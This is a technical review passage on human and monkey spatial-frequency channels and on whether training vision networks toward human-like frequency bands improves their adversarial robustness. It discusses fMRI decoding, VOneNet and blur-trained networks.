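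Longer viewing would be a good test of this account. If it is right, the best filter should change with the presentation time and begin to weaken the coarsest frequencies as well. Wolff and colleagues didn't try this, partly because people who look for longer make fewer errors, and a larger share of those errors are slips of attention that no model could predict. People who look for longer also move their eyes several times, so the task is less purely perceptual.

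### Agreement, accuracy and attack

A model must give up some accuracy to maximize its error consistency with people. If people get 72 percent of pictures right and a model gets all of them right, they match on 72 percent, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency for the whole benchmark. The highest possible average error consistency is 0.674, and a model can reach it only with an accuracy of about 67 percent. A model could even agree with people more than they agree with each other, by giving answers that lie between theirs.

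Some of the gain from blur may therefore come from lowering the model's accuracy from 78 percent to 72 percent, the human average. κ can't exceed 0.84 with the original accuracies, but it can reach 1 when they are equal. If κ grew in proportion to this limit, equal accuracy alone would raise it from 0.28 to about 0.33, a little over half the way to 0.37. This is a rough estimate because the benchmark calculates κ separately for each distortion and strength. A fairer control would lower accuracy to 72 percent in a way unrelated to frequency and measure how much κ changed. Adding random errors would not help, since the model has to fail on the same pictures as people do.

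None of these scores measures adversarial robustness. Blur would remove most of a high-frequency perturbation computed for the unblurred model, so such an attack might fail. But an attacker who knew about the blur could use lower frequencies, and the blur would let through 94 percent of a perturbation at 5 cycles per image.

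## Brain measurements of the band used for recognition

In experiments with noise and blur, researchers infer the human band from people's answers, which can't show where in the brain it arises. In 2026 Subramanian and colleagues repeated the masking test on ten people in a brain scanner. They measured which noise each stage of the visual system responds to, and which noise makes it hard to identify the picture from that stage's activity.

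### What the scanner records

Functional MRI measures nerve cell activity indirectly. When brain tissue becomes active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows to it over the next few seconds. Oxygen changes the magnetic properties of blood, and the scanner detects this change as the BOLD (blood-oxygen-level-dependent) signal. Here the scanner took one reading a second from each cube of tissue 2 millimetres wide, which holds hundreds of thousands of cells.

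Visual signals reach the cortex in V1, at the back of the brain. The ventral stream, the pathway for recognizing objects, runs from V1 through V2, V3 and V4 to ventral temporal cortex on the underside of the brain. V1 cells respond to edges and stripes in small parts of the scene. Ventral temporal cortex has regions that respond most to faces, bodies or places.

The researchers combined ten low-contrast greyscale photographs, each from a different category, with the seven noise bands and four noise strengths from the 2023 experiment. They also showed the noise alone on plain grey. Each picture appeared for 3 seconds, followed by a 1-second gap. Each person saw every combination of photograph and noise condition three times, and every clean photograph 19 times. Throughout, people watched a dot at the centre of the screen and pressed a button when it changed colour.

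The BOLD response to a picture lasts much longer than 4 seconds, so responses to successive pictures overlap. The researchers separated them by modelling the signal at each location as a sum of delayed responses, one per picture. This gave each picture a response strength at every location. A picture's activity pattern is the set of its response strengths across one visual area.

### Decoding a picture from an activity pattern

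For each photograph $k$, the researchers averaged the patterns from its clean presentations to get a prototype $\mu_k$. To decode a new pattern $y$, they chose the photograph whose prototype correlated best with it:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_k \; \rho(y, \mu_k)$$

Suppose the pattern for a noisy image of a dog correlates 0.31 with the dog prototype and 0.35 with the bear prototype. The decoder then outputs "bear", which counts as an error. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

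The noise-response band is the range of spatial frequencies in which noise shown without a photograph activates a brain area. The recognition band is the range in which noise added to a photograph lowers decoding accuracy. Noise tolerance is the power at which noise in the most harmful band halves that accuracy.

| Measure | Edges of the band | V1 | Ventral temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-response band | half the peak response | 2 octaves | 5 octaves |
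| Recognition band | twice the minimum threshold power | about 2 octaves | about 2 octaves |
| Noise tolerance | – | 1 (reference) | about 8 |

The noise-response band widens steadily along the ventral stream and shifts towards lower frequencies, but the recognition band stays centred on 19 cycles per image, close to the revised position of the band measured from people's answers. Based on the screen's dimensions, the photographs were about 10.6 degrees wide, so 19 cycles per image is about 1.8 cycles per degree. An eightfold rise in tolerated noise power means the noise can have 2.8 times the standard deviation.

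Responses to noise also weaken from V1 to ventral temporal cortex. Noise needs about 256 times as much power to evoke as strong a response as a photograph in ventral temporal cortex as it does in V1. When a photograph and noise appear together, V1's response is close to the sum of its responses to each alone, but in ventral temporal cortex the photograph strongly suppresses the response to the noise.

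Subramanian and colleagues conclude that V1 sets the width of the recognition band, and that later areas reduce the effect of noise without narrowing the band further.

### The two widths on one scale

The figures of 5 and 2 octaves are not directly comparable, because the edges of the two bands are defined differently. The noise-response band is measured at half height, which gives a width of $2w\sqrt{2\ln 2}$ for a Gaussian tuning curve with standard deviation $w$ in octaves. The definition used for the recognition band gives $2w\sqrt{\ln 2}$, so the same curve is 1.4 times as wide when measured at half height. Under the recognition band's definition, the noise-response band would widen from about 1.4 octaves in V1 to 3.5 in ventral temporal cortex, making it narrower than the 2-octave recognition band in V1 and wider in ventral temporal cortex.

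After this correction, there is still a contrast between a widening band and a constant one, but it is smaller than in the published figures. The fits also handle strong noise differently. The decoding model applies the tuning curve before the effect of noise levels off, whereas the noise-response model applies it afterwards. Because levelling off flattens a curve, this could make the noise-response band look wider.

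### Whether V1 sets the width

The constant recognition band is good evidence that areas after V1 don't narrow it. But V1 was the earliest stage the researchers measured, so the band may already be narrow when signals reach V1. Losses in the eye, for example, contribute to the contrast sensitivity that Chung and colleagues used to explain the letter channel.

V1 also carries information outside a narrow band. *Spatial frequency encoding and decoding in macaque V1* reports that coarse patterns, from 0.25 to 1 cycle per degree, produce clearly distinct activity in monkeys. However, the activity distinguishes orientations poorly at these frequencies and best at 4 cycles per degree. The recognition band could therefore be narrow because only some frequencies give precise information about edges, even though V1 responds to many more.

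A single fixed filter in V1 also can't easily explain the band's position. Such a filter would stay at the same number of cycles per degree whatever the size of the picture, but Yancy and colleagues found that the band measured from people's answers moves to lower frequencies as the picture gets larger. Either the brain selects among V1's filters, or larger pictures activate parts of V1 that serve peripheral vision and respond best to coarser patterns. The scanner experiment used only one picture size, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

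### Ten pictures and a fixation task

The band was narrow even though people in the scanner were attending to a dot and didn't have to recognize anything. Subramanian and colleagues argue that a narrow band therefore doesn't require attention to the object. But the band might still change when people try to name what they see.

An earlier experiment with an active task supports the idea that later areas reduce noise. In *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) scanned eight people while they judged whether objects were animate. Independent noise in each pixel made decoding less accurate in V1 to V4, but made no significant difference in three higher areas. Noise with the coarse structure of natural images reduced accuracy more than pixel noise did in V1 to V4 and in two of the three higher areas.

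Jang and colleagues suggest that higher areas combine information over larger regions, which averages out pixel noise but not coarse noise. Their experiment doesn't measure a bandwidth, because the noise wasn't confined to narrow bands. After they trained a convolutional network, VGG-19, on noisy pictures, its tolerance of pixel noise rose from layer to layer, so a network can learn progressive noise reduction like the brain's.

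Because the experiment used only one photograph per category, the decoder can succeed by matching the arrangement of light and dark in a particular dog photograph, without any information that would help identify another dog, as recognition requires. The experiment shows which noise disrupts the match between a picture and its stored pattern, but it is an assumption that the same noise would disrupt recognition of new pictures from the same brain activity.

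The eightfold rise in tolerance may also be too large, because the criterion, a halving of accuracy, is not adjusted for chance. Suppose the decoder identifies 80 percent of clean pictures from V1 and 30 percent from a later area, where chance is 10 percent. When accuracy has halved to 40 and 15 percent, V1 has lost 40 of its 70 points above chance, and the later area 15 of its 20. The later area has to lose a larger share of its above-chance accuracy to meet the criterion, so it would look more tolerant even if noise affected both areas equally.

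Jang and colleagues found lower decoding accuracy in higher areas, as is common in such studies. Subramanian and colleagues plot accuracy relative to each area's clean baseline, which hides any such difference. A difference in decoding accuracy doesn't affect the 256-fold change in the response to noise, because that measure doesn't use decoding.

The comparison with behaviour is also uneven. Noise tolerance in ventral temporal cortex approaches that of the fourteen people tested in 2023, but those people chose among sixteen categories, each with many photographs. The researchers note that people might tolerate more noise if they only had to tell ten known pictures apart.

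### A channel recovered from a model

Before the scanner experiment, Ozcelik and colleagues tried to find the channel using an encoding model, a program that predicts the brain's response to any picture. For each noise condition, they counted how often the predicted response to a noisy picture correlated better with the response to its clean original than with the responses to a set of other pictures.

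They treated these counts as accuracies and found a channel one octave wide in every modelled area, both V1 to V4 and the areas selective for particular categories. In the later scans, the width was also constant across areas, but it was 2 octaves. The match with the one-octave human channel is less impressive now that the 2026 refit has replaced that figure with 1.5 octaves.

The method can also test many more pictures than anyone could view in a scanner, but it depends on the model correctly predicting the brain's responses to noisy pictures. If the model handles noise differently from the brain, the method measures the model's channel instead of the brain's. The later scans were needed to check this, and they confirm the channel's constancy more strongly than its exact width.

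### Frequency coding in monkey inferior temporal cortex

Electrodes can follow individual cells from moment to moment, which functional MRI can't do. In *The Spatial Frequency Representation Predicts Category Coding in the Inferior Temporal Cortex* (2025), Toosi, Karami and colleagues recorded 266 cells in the inferior temporal cortex of two monkeys. This area is the last stage of the monkey's ventral stream and roughly corresponds to human ventral temporal cortex.

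The monkeys saw faces and objects filtered into five bands between 1 and 75 cycles per image, along with scrambled versions that kept the frequencies but no longer showed a face or object. A classifier identified the band of a scrambled picture from the cells' responses about 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance. It was most accurate for the coarsest band.

The cells' preferences shifted toward the finest band within a fraction of a second. From 70 to 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared, 16 percent of the cells with a clear preference responded most to that band. In the next 100 milliseconds, 47 percent did. The BOLD signal is far too slow to separate these phases. So if human cells behave similarly, an area that responds first to coarse patterns and then to fine ones would seem to have a wide noise-response band, even if its tuning were narrower at any one moment.

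Toosi and colleagues applied the same analysis to the last layers of nine convolutional networks. For seven of them, the classifier identified the frequency band of scrambled pictures 89 to 96 percent of the time. The classifier had clean outputs from whole layers of each network but only noisy responses from 266 brain cells, so this result doesn't show that networks encode frequency better than the brain. A ResNet-18 with random weights reached 94 percent, almost the same as the trained version, so high accuracy didn't always require training.

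The monkeys and the networks differed more clearly in how frequency preference related to category. In the monkeys, the cells that preferred fine detail were the best at separating faces from scrambled pictures. The networks had groups of units with similar frequency preferences, but those preferences didn't predict how well the groups separated categories.

The evidence for this difference is weak. Only 6 percent of the cells, about 16, preferred fine detail, and scrambled pictures raised the average firing rate by only about 3 spikes per second, from a baseline of 23. One reviewer considered the conclusions about categories premature with so few pictures. Toosi and colleagues found the same early preference for coarse patterns when they showed pictures for 200 milliseconds instead of 33, so brief presentation probably doesn't explain that preference.

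These recordings show which spatial frequencies produce different activity in the cells, but not which frequencies an animal needs to recognize an object, so none of them measures a recognition channel.

### Whether a narrow band buys robustness

An ideal observer would use every informative frequency. Subramanian and colleagues propose that people instead rely on only a narrow band, which loses some information but makes recognition more robust. People plausibly do lose information this way, since noise-free frequencies outside the band could have helped them identify the pictures. Whether the narrow band makes recognition more robust depends on the kind of disturbance.

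The scans partly support the idea that a narrow band protects against random noise. Noise far from 19 cycles per image does little harm to decoding in any area, as expected. But tolerance of noise inside the band rises along the ventral stream while the band's width stays the same. Narrowing can't explain that rise, so much of the noise robustness must come from something else.

The scans provide no direct evidence about adversarial attack, because nobody computed a perturbation to change the brain's response or the decoder's output. To support the claim that broad tuning makes networks vulnerable, the 2026 paper cites a 2023 experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, but that experiment found that adversarially trained networks with wider channels resisted attack better.

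Tolerance of random noise is also a poor guide to adversarial robustness. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested adversarial images directly on cells in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, recording from 21 sites over six days. Each day they used a network model of the sites to compute image perturbations, showed the monkey the perturbed images, and refitted the model to improve the next day's attack.

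They measured a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response $r$ within an $L_2$ attack size $\epsilon$, averaged over photographs $x$ and divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of its responses to clean photographs:

$$\tilde{s}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\epsilon} |r(x) - r(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites may be more sensitive than these measurements show, because Guo and colleagues knew the networks' weights but had only an approximate model of the brain to attack.

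Perturbations of size 4 were enough, on average, to make a site respond to a photograph from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its most preferred. Even perturbations of size 1, which people could barely detect, changed the sites' responses, and random noise of the same size had much less effect. For comparison, the weakest noise in the scanner experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.02, has an $L_2$ size of about 8 on a 224-pixel colour image. A visual system can thus tolerate large random noise and still contain cells that respond strongly to a much smaller computed perturbation.

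Adversarial training widens a network's channel, yet units in the adversarially trained networks resisted attack at least as well as the monkey's cells. This counts against the idea that a narrow band protects individual cells from attack. The comparison isn't decisive, because nobody measured the monkey's recognition band. Also, a change in one site's response doesn't mean that the animal misidentifies the object. Guo and colleagues suggest that later processing may correct errors in individual cells, or that primate recognition is less robust than people assume.

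A narrow band would also leave an attacker many frequency components to adjust. A perfect filter from 9.5 to 38 cycles per image (2 octaves centred on 19) would still let through about 4,250 of the 50,176 independent components in a 224 × 224-pixel greyscale picture.

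## Training networks to use the human band

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026), Zhenan Shao, Tianyu Ren and colleagues changed which frequencies networks rely on to test directly whether this affects robustness. They began with networks that had become more robust by learning from brain scans, and asked whether a change in the frequencies these networks relied on explained the improvement.

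### Learning from brain activity

The networks came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Each was a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. It was trained both to name the object in a picture and to reproduce the activity that the picture evoked in one area of the human brain, as recorded by functional MRI.

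Seven networks each learned from a different brain area, from V1 to the temporal-occipital region, a late stage of the ventral stream. Networks that learned from later areas resisted attack better. Networks that learned from random signals, or from brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not show the same improvement, so the improvement must have come from information in the brain responses.

### Reading a network's frequencies from an attack

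An attacker who can make only small changes gets the most from them at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. The spectrum of the perturbation therefore shows which frequencies most easily change the network's answer. Shao and colleagues attacked each network with projected gradient descent at an $L_\infty$ size of 4/255, and kept the perturbations that turned a right answer into a wrong one, about 1,900 per network. They calculated the power of each perturbation $\delta$ at horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$, averaged over the three colour channels $c$:

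$$P(u,v) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\left|\mathcal{F}(\delta_c)(u,v)\right|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. They then combined the power at all orientations and calculated the share of the total in each octave. They measured a network's reliance on an octave by comparing its share with that of an ordinary ResNet-18. For example, if 15 percent of the power lies between 28 and 56 cycles per image for the ordinary network and 17 percent for a brain-trained one, the brain-trained network's reliance on that octave is 2 percentage points higher.

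The comparison with an ordinary network matters because a large share of power in the top octave does not by itself show that a network prefers fine detail. Higher octaves contain more gratings, so for frequencies up to 112 cycles per image, even random pixel noise has three quarters of its power in the top octave.

Across the brain-trained and control networks, changes in reliance tracked the gain in robustness in four of the six bands:

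| Band (cycles per image) | Rank correlation with robustness gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| below 3.5 | +0.87 | 0.001 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 | 0.033 |
| 28 to 56 | +0.98 | below 0.001 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 | 0.004 |

In the 2023 analysis, the human channel spans the band from 28 to 56. The spectra were nearly the same with other attack sizes, an $L_2$ limit, and a single-step attack.

The p-values are consistent with a sample of ten networks, seven trained on brain activity and three controls. With ten networks and no ties, a rank correlation of 0.98 means that the two rankings differ only by two swaps of adjacent networks. But a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, and here the shifts in reliance were small. The shares of power also add up to 100 percent, so a network whose perturbations have a smaller share in the top octave must have a larger share elsewhere.

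Another reason not to infer causation from the correlation is that robustness rises along the sequence of seven brain areas. Any other property that changes steadily along that sequence will correlate with robustness, whether or not it contributes to it.

### Scrambling everything outside a band

To test for a cause, Shao and colleagues trained new ResNet-18s from scratch on altered pictures in which only a chosen band showed where things were. Simply filtering out the other frequencies worked poorly. When they filtered pictures to the band from 28 to 56 cycles per image, the networks' reliance on that band rose only a little, and none of the networks trained on filtered pictures became more robust. They suggest that filtering only removes cues. The same cues remain in the unfiltered training pictures, and nothing discourages the network from using them.

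Phase scrambling makes the other frequencies useless without removing them. The phase of a grating is the position of its stripes. An edge appears where gratings of many frequencies line up, so shifting each grating by a random amount destroys the edge but leaves the power at every frequency unchanged. In the photograph of the tabby cat, scrambling everything outside 28 to 56 cycles per image would leave the finer stripes roughly in place but break up the dark body into random blotches.

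The researchers controlled the scrambling with a mask $M$, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each frequency. If $\phi$ is the original phase and $\phi_r$ a random one, the new phase is the angle of a weighted sum:

$$\phi' = \angle\left(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\,e^{i\phi_r}\right)$$

Where $M$ is 1, the grating keeps its original phase, and where $M$ is 0, it gets a random one. Where $M$ is 0.5, the new phase is halfway between the original and random phases, so the stripes move by at most a quarter of a cycle.

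They used four masks, each at a weak and a strong dose, where the dose is the share of training pictures that they altered:

| Target | Frequencies left intact | Weak dose | Strong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 human band | bell curve one octave wide, meant to cover 28 to 56 | 30% | 50% |
| Lowest frequencies | below 3.5 | 30% | 50% |
| Fixed low-pass | those that a blur of 1.5 pixels would pass | 30% | 50% |
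| Mixed low-pass | those that a blur of 1 to 5 pixels (weak) or 1 to 8 pixels (strong) would pass | 31% | 80% |

Shao and colleagues describe the doses as 30 and 50 percent, but the probabilities they give for the mixed condition add up to 31 and 80 percent. In the low-pass conditions, they used the blur's frequency curve only as the mask and did not blur the pictures.

The two low-pass masks overlap with the 2023 human band. The 1.5-pixel mask has a value of 0.50 at 28 cycles per image and 0.06 at 56. This overlap could explain why other researchers had found that training on blurred pictures improves robustness. If so, the low-pass masks should improve robustness more than the lowest frequencies alone, and the human band should improve it most.

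For each condition, the researchers trained five networks with different random starting weights to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet categories. They then tested the networks on 2,500 photographs, otherwise unaltered, that they attacked using projected gradient descent at seven $L_\infty$ sizes, from 1/255 to 7/255. The robustness score was the area under the curve of accuracy against attack size.

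### Bias toward the band lowers robustness

Networks biased toward the 2023 human band were clearly less robust than ordinary ones, and the strong dose reduced robustness more than the weak one. Networks biased toward low frequencies were about as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. The paper plots these scores but does not list their exact values. In each condition, the attack spectra showed higher reliance on the target band, so the training had changed the networks as intended.

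*Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract on the same project, reports that none of the frequency biases improved robustness. The "modest" gain for low frequencies in the full paper is therefore best treated as a small effect.

The brain-trained networks relied more on both the lowest frequencies and the 28–56 band, so perhaps a network needs both to be robust. Shao and colleagues tested this by leaving one of the two bands, chosen at random, intact in each altered picture. Of all the conditions, this one produced spectra most like those of the brain-trained networks, but the networks trained this way were still less robust than ordinary ones.

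They also compared the low-frequency bias with brain training. They trained separate networks with the same recipe as the brain-trained ones, starting from ImageNet-trained weights, and raised the strong dose for the lowest frequencies to 80 percent. These networks shifted toward low frequencies about twice as far as the brain-trained networks, and up to four times as far with the mixed mask. But the networks biased toward the lowest frequencies did not outperform any of the seven brain-trained networks. Those with the mixed mask only matched the network trained on the lateral occipital area, which had shifted minimally toward low frequencies. If low frequencies were the main reason for the brain-trained networks' robustness, a larger shift should have produced a larger gain.

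### Why a narrow band could make an attack easier

A simple model suggests why concentrating on one band might do harm. Suppose a network adds up evidence $s_k$ from several bands with weights $w_k$, and answers correctly as long as the total is above zero. The smallest $L_2$ perturbation that brings the total down to zero has size

$$\epsilon_{\min} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}}$$

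If $n$ bands have equal evidence $s$ and equal weights, this equals $s\sqrt{n}$. A network that uses four octaves can then withstand a perturbation twice as large as a network that uses only one can, because the attacker has to overcome evidence in all four.

Real networks are not linear, the attacks in this experiment had an $L_\infty$ limit, and the evidence is unlikely to be equal in every octave. Still, the model fits the finding that adversarial training widens the channel.

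### Scrambling one band only

A robust network might need a band even if relying more on that band doesn't improve robustness. Shao and colleagues tested whether networks need the 28–56 band by using the opposite masks, which scramble one band and leave the rest of the picture intact. Scrambling the 28–56 band during training lowered robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image lowered it more. The 28–56 band may therefore contribute to robustness, but it is not uniquely necessary. Some of the drop in robustness may also have come from networks compensating by relying more on the highest frequencies.

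Robustness thus fell whether the 28–56 band was the only intact part of the altered pictures or the only scrambled part. Scrambling itself may cause some of the harm, because training on altered pictures could lower accuracy on clean pictures, which accuracy under attack can't normally exceed. Comparing each network's accuracy under attack with its own clean accuracy would help separate this effect from any effect of the choice of band.

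Scrambling can't be the whole explanation, because pictures that are intact only below 3.5 cycles per image are even more damaged, and training on them did not lower robustness. But the experiment had no other one-octave target, such as 7 to 14 or 14 to 28 cycles per image, so it is unclear whether the 28–56 band in particular lowers robustness or whether any single octave in the middle of the range would.

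### Whether the networks became more like the brain

Shao and colleagues also tested whether a frequency bias makes a network represent pictures more like the brain does. They took 1,000 photographs and calculated how far apart each pair lay in the network's last layer before the answer. They did the same with one person's brain activity in V1, V4 and the temporal-occipital region. They then measured the similarity between the network and each brain area as the rank correlation between their two sets of 499,500 distances.

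Most frequency-biased networks, including those biased toward both bands at once, scored about the same as ordinary ones. The strong mixed low-pass training made networks modestly more similar to V1 and V4, but brain training increased the similarity much more. The brain-trained networks had an advantage because they had learned from these areas, so their scores serve as a reference for what training can achieve.

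Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequencies is a by-product of learning from the brain. They think brain-trained networks learn to use features that stay stable when an object moves or turns, and that these features happen to lie mostly at certain frequencies. They suspect the robustness comes from how the networks arrange categories. Brain-trained networks place pictures of the same category closer together and make the categories easier to separate. In the earlier project, training on only the coarse layout of the brain's representations produced a similar benefit. This explanation fits the results, but the frequency experiments don't test it.

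### Which band the masks preserved

The researchers took their target from the 2023 analysis, which centres the human channel on 39.6 cycles per image. The 2026 refit puts the centre at 14 to 19. A one-octave mask centred on 39.6 has a value of 0.04 at 19 cycles per image, so it would scramble that frequency almost completely. If the refit is right, the experiment trained networks away from the human band.

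The mask's formula adds a complication. As printed, it is a bell curve over $\log_2$ of the frequency in cycles per image, with a mean of 4.5, which puts the centre at

$$2^{4.5} \approx 22.6 \text{ cycles per image}$$

The mean of 4.5 comes from Subramanian and colleagues, who counted octaves upward from 1.75 cycles per image, not from 1. If the training code follows the printed formula, the mask covered about 16 to 32 cycles per image and had a value of 0.84 at 19, which would accidentally have made the experiment a reasonable test of the newer position. But the plots mark 28 to 56 as the target, and Shao and colleagues describe a rise in reliance on the targeted range, so the formula is more likely a misprint. Calculating the mask from their public code would show which band it covered.

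In either case, a bias toward one octave in the middle of the range lowered robustness. Whether this result and the 0.98 correlation apply to the human band depends on where that band lies. Shao and colleagues report no significant correlation for the octave from 14 to 28, which contains the newer centre of 19.

### Reliance without a measured channel

Nobody has run the masking test on these networks, so it is unknown whether their channels became narrower. In the attack spectra, more of the perturbation's power lay in the target band than before. But a channel can gain a higher peak and stay just as wide, so these networks could still fail in noise at 7 or 112 cycles per image. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen to a network with a channel as narrow as a person's.

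But the experiment does show that the 0.98 correlation is a poor guide to what makes networks robust. Shao and colleagues measured reliance the same way in the brain-trained networks and in the ones they deliberately biased. Higher reliance on the 28–56 band went with more robustness in the brain-trained networks and less in the biased ones. This contrast doesn't depend on what a masking test would show.

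Another limitation is that they changed the training pictures but not the architecture. At test time, the networks still received every frequency and could use all of them, whereas some of the limits on human vision are built into the eye and brain. A fixed filter inside the network might work better. Zhe Li and colleagues, for example, made networks more robust by placing a fixed low-pass layer in front of them. But such a layer also changes the gradients that the attacker follows, so part of the gain may reflect a less effective attack. The result for the human band therefore applies to networks that learn a preference from pictures, and a built-in band remains to be tested.

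No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have deliberately narrowed a network's channel and then confirmed the change by masking. A convincing experiment would also include other target bands of the same width and use a masking criterion tied to each network's own accuracy.

### Other training inspired by human vision

Other groups have copied features of human vision without aiming at a one-octave band. Jang and Tong mixed blurred pictures into the training set (*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, 2024). Lu, Thorat and colleagues gradually improved the quality of the training pictures, as a child's vision improves (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025). Dapello, Marques and colleagues built VOneNet, whose first stage is modelled on V1 (*Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs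 Improves Robustness*, 2020).

| Method | Accuracy under attack, compared with an ordinary network | Attack (projected gradient descent) | Frequency measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur, average of eight networks | 19.6%, up from 13.6% | $L_\infty$ 0.001 | tuning of single units |
| Strong blur, average of eight networks | 12.0%, up from 4.5% | $L_2$ 1 | tuning of single units |
| Developmental diet, ResNet-50 | 39%, up from 11% | $L_\infty$ 0.001 | none |
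| VOneNet, based on ResNet-50 | 51.1%, up from 16.4% | average of several, including $L_\infty$ 1/1020 and 1/255 | channel, by masking |

These attacks are weak. An $L_\infty$ size of 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255, the smallest size that Shao and colleagues used. The rows are also not directly comparable, because the networks differ in their training pictures and number of categories.

### Blurred training pictures

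Jang and Tong trained ordinary, weak-blur and strong-blur versions of eight convolutional networks on greyscale ImageNet pictures. For the strong-blur version, a fifth of the pictures stayed sharp and the rest had a blur of 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels. For the weak-blur version, 69 percent stayed sharp, a share based on measurements of how often the point people look at next is out of focus in everyday tasks. Under the $L_2$ attack, the weak-blur networks scored 7.1 percent, between the scores of the ordinary and strong-blur networks.

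Each unit's frequency tuning was measured by showing the network gratings and recording which frequencies made the unit respond most. After blur training, units preferred lower frequencies, and in most networks their tuning became broader, especially in the middle layers. Despite the broader tuning, the blur-trained networks were more robust and classified cue-conflict images by shape more often, over 60 percent of the time with strong blur.

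The tuning of single units is distinct from the channel of the whole network. Jang and Tong did not run a masking test, but one might show a narrower channel despite the units' broader tuning, because the strong-blur networks were also much more robust to random pixel noise.

Shao and colleagues copied the blur levels for their mixed mask from this experiment. When they trained networks on blurred pictures, they found no gain in robustness. Their networks were smaller and learned only 50 categories, but the difference in attack size may matter more. A gain of 6 percentage points at an attack size of 0.001 could easily disappear at four times that size or more.

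### A developmental diet

Newborns see a blurred world with weak contrast and little colour. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of visual sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25, and changed the training pictures to match these measurements. In the version that balances shape bias against accuracy, each pass through the training set represented two months of life.

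One study modelled contrast sensitivity by deleting every frequency component of a picture whose power fell below a threshold, and lowered the threshold as the network's simulated age increased. In photographs the weak components are mostly the fine ones, so the threshold acts much like a low-pass filter, but it keeps any fine detail with enough power to exceed it.

The contrast threshold mattered more than the blur. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 0.34. Blur alone raised it to 0.41, the contrast threshold alone to 0.73, and all three changes together to 0.85. The contrast threshold was also the most effective single defence against attack. A fixed frequency cutoff is therefore unlikely to explain most of the benefit, because blur is the change most like a fixed cutoff.

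Lu and colleagues obtained similar robustness when they replaced the threshold with a smooth contrast sensitivity curve and multiplied the picture's frequency components by it. Human contrast sensitivity may also explain the letter channel, so it would be useful to run a masking test on a network trained this way to see whether it develops a human-like channel.

Lu and colleagues use "black-box attacks" in an unusual sense, to mean random noise that doesn't depend on the network's weights. An earlier abstract, *Getting into Shape* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), reports adversarial results only of this kind. The improvement from 11 to 39 percent, however, was measured with a real attack that uses the network's weights. Networks with adversarial training also resisted such attacks well, but they handled random noise less well and took 4.6 times as much computing time to train.

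### A first stage modelled on V1

VOneNet replaces the first layers of an ordinary network with fixed filters for edges and stripes. Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' sizes, orientations and frequencies from measurements of V1 cells in monkeys. They added random noise to each filter's output, with a variance equal to the strength of the response, because nerve cells' responses vary by about that much. They trained the rest of the network on ImageNet in the usual way.

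Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 75.6 to 71.7 percent with VOneNet and to 62.4 percent with adversarial training at 4/255. Under attack, the two were nearly equal, at 51.1 and 52.3 percent.

To find out which parts of the V1 stage were responsible, the researchers removed them one at a time and retrained the network:

| Part removed | Change in accuracy under attack (percentage points) |
|---|---|
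| Filters above 2 cycles per degree | −3.8 |
| Filters below 2 cycles per degree | −1.6 |
| Random noise | −30.6 |

The researchers treated a picture as 8 degrees wide, so 2 cycles per degree equals 16 cycles per image. Removing all the filters on either side of that frequency made little difference. Without the noise, however, the network scored only about 20 percent, not far above an ordinary ResNet-50.

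Random noise can make a network look more robust than it is by obscuring the gradients that an attack uses. Dapello and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging ten estimates of the gradient at every step of the attack. When they switched the noise off after training, the network kept more than half of its gain in robustness, evidently because training with noise had taught the later layers to use more stable features. But adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 produced less than half of VOneNet's total improvement on attacks and damaged pictures combined.

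Later work has added more stages of human vision to networks. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) describes a first stage that imitates the processing before V1. Adding this stage improved robustness to damaged pictures by 12.3 percent relative to an ordinary network, and by 18.5 percent when combined with a V1 stage. In *Spatial Frequency Decoupling*, Arslan, Fux and colleagues (2024) found in recordings of people's brain activity that low frequencies are processed before high ones, and built networks that follow the same order. Those networks coped better with changes of viewpoint and with air turbulence, but neither this result nor the earlier one concerns adversarial attacks.

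VOneNet is the only one of these networks with a measured channel. In the 2023 masking test, its channel was 4.2 octaves wide, about the same as ResNet-50's, and was centred lower, at 27 cycles per image. Copying V1 tripled the network's accuracy under weak attacks, but there was no sign that it narrowed the channel.
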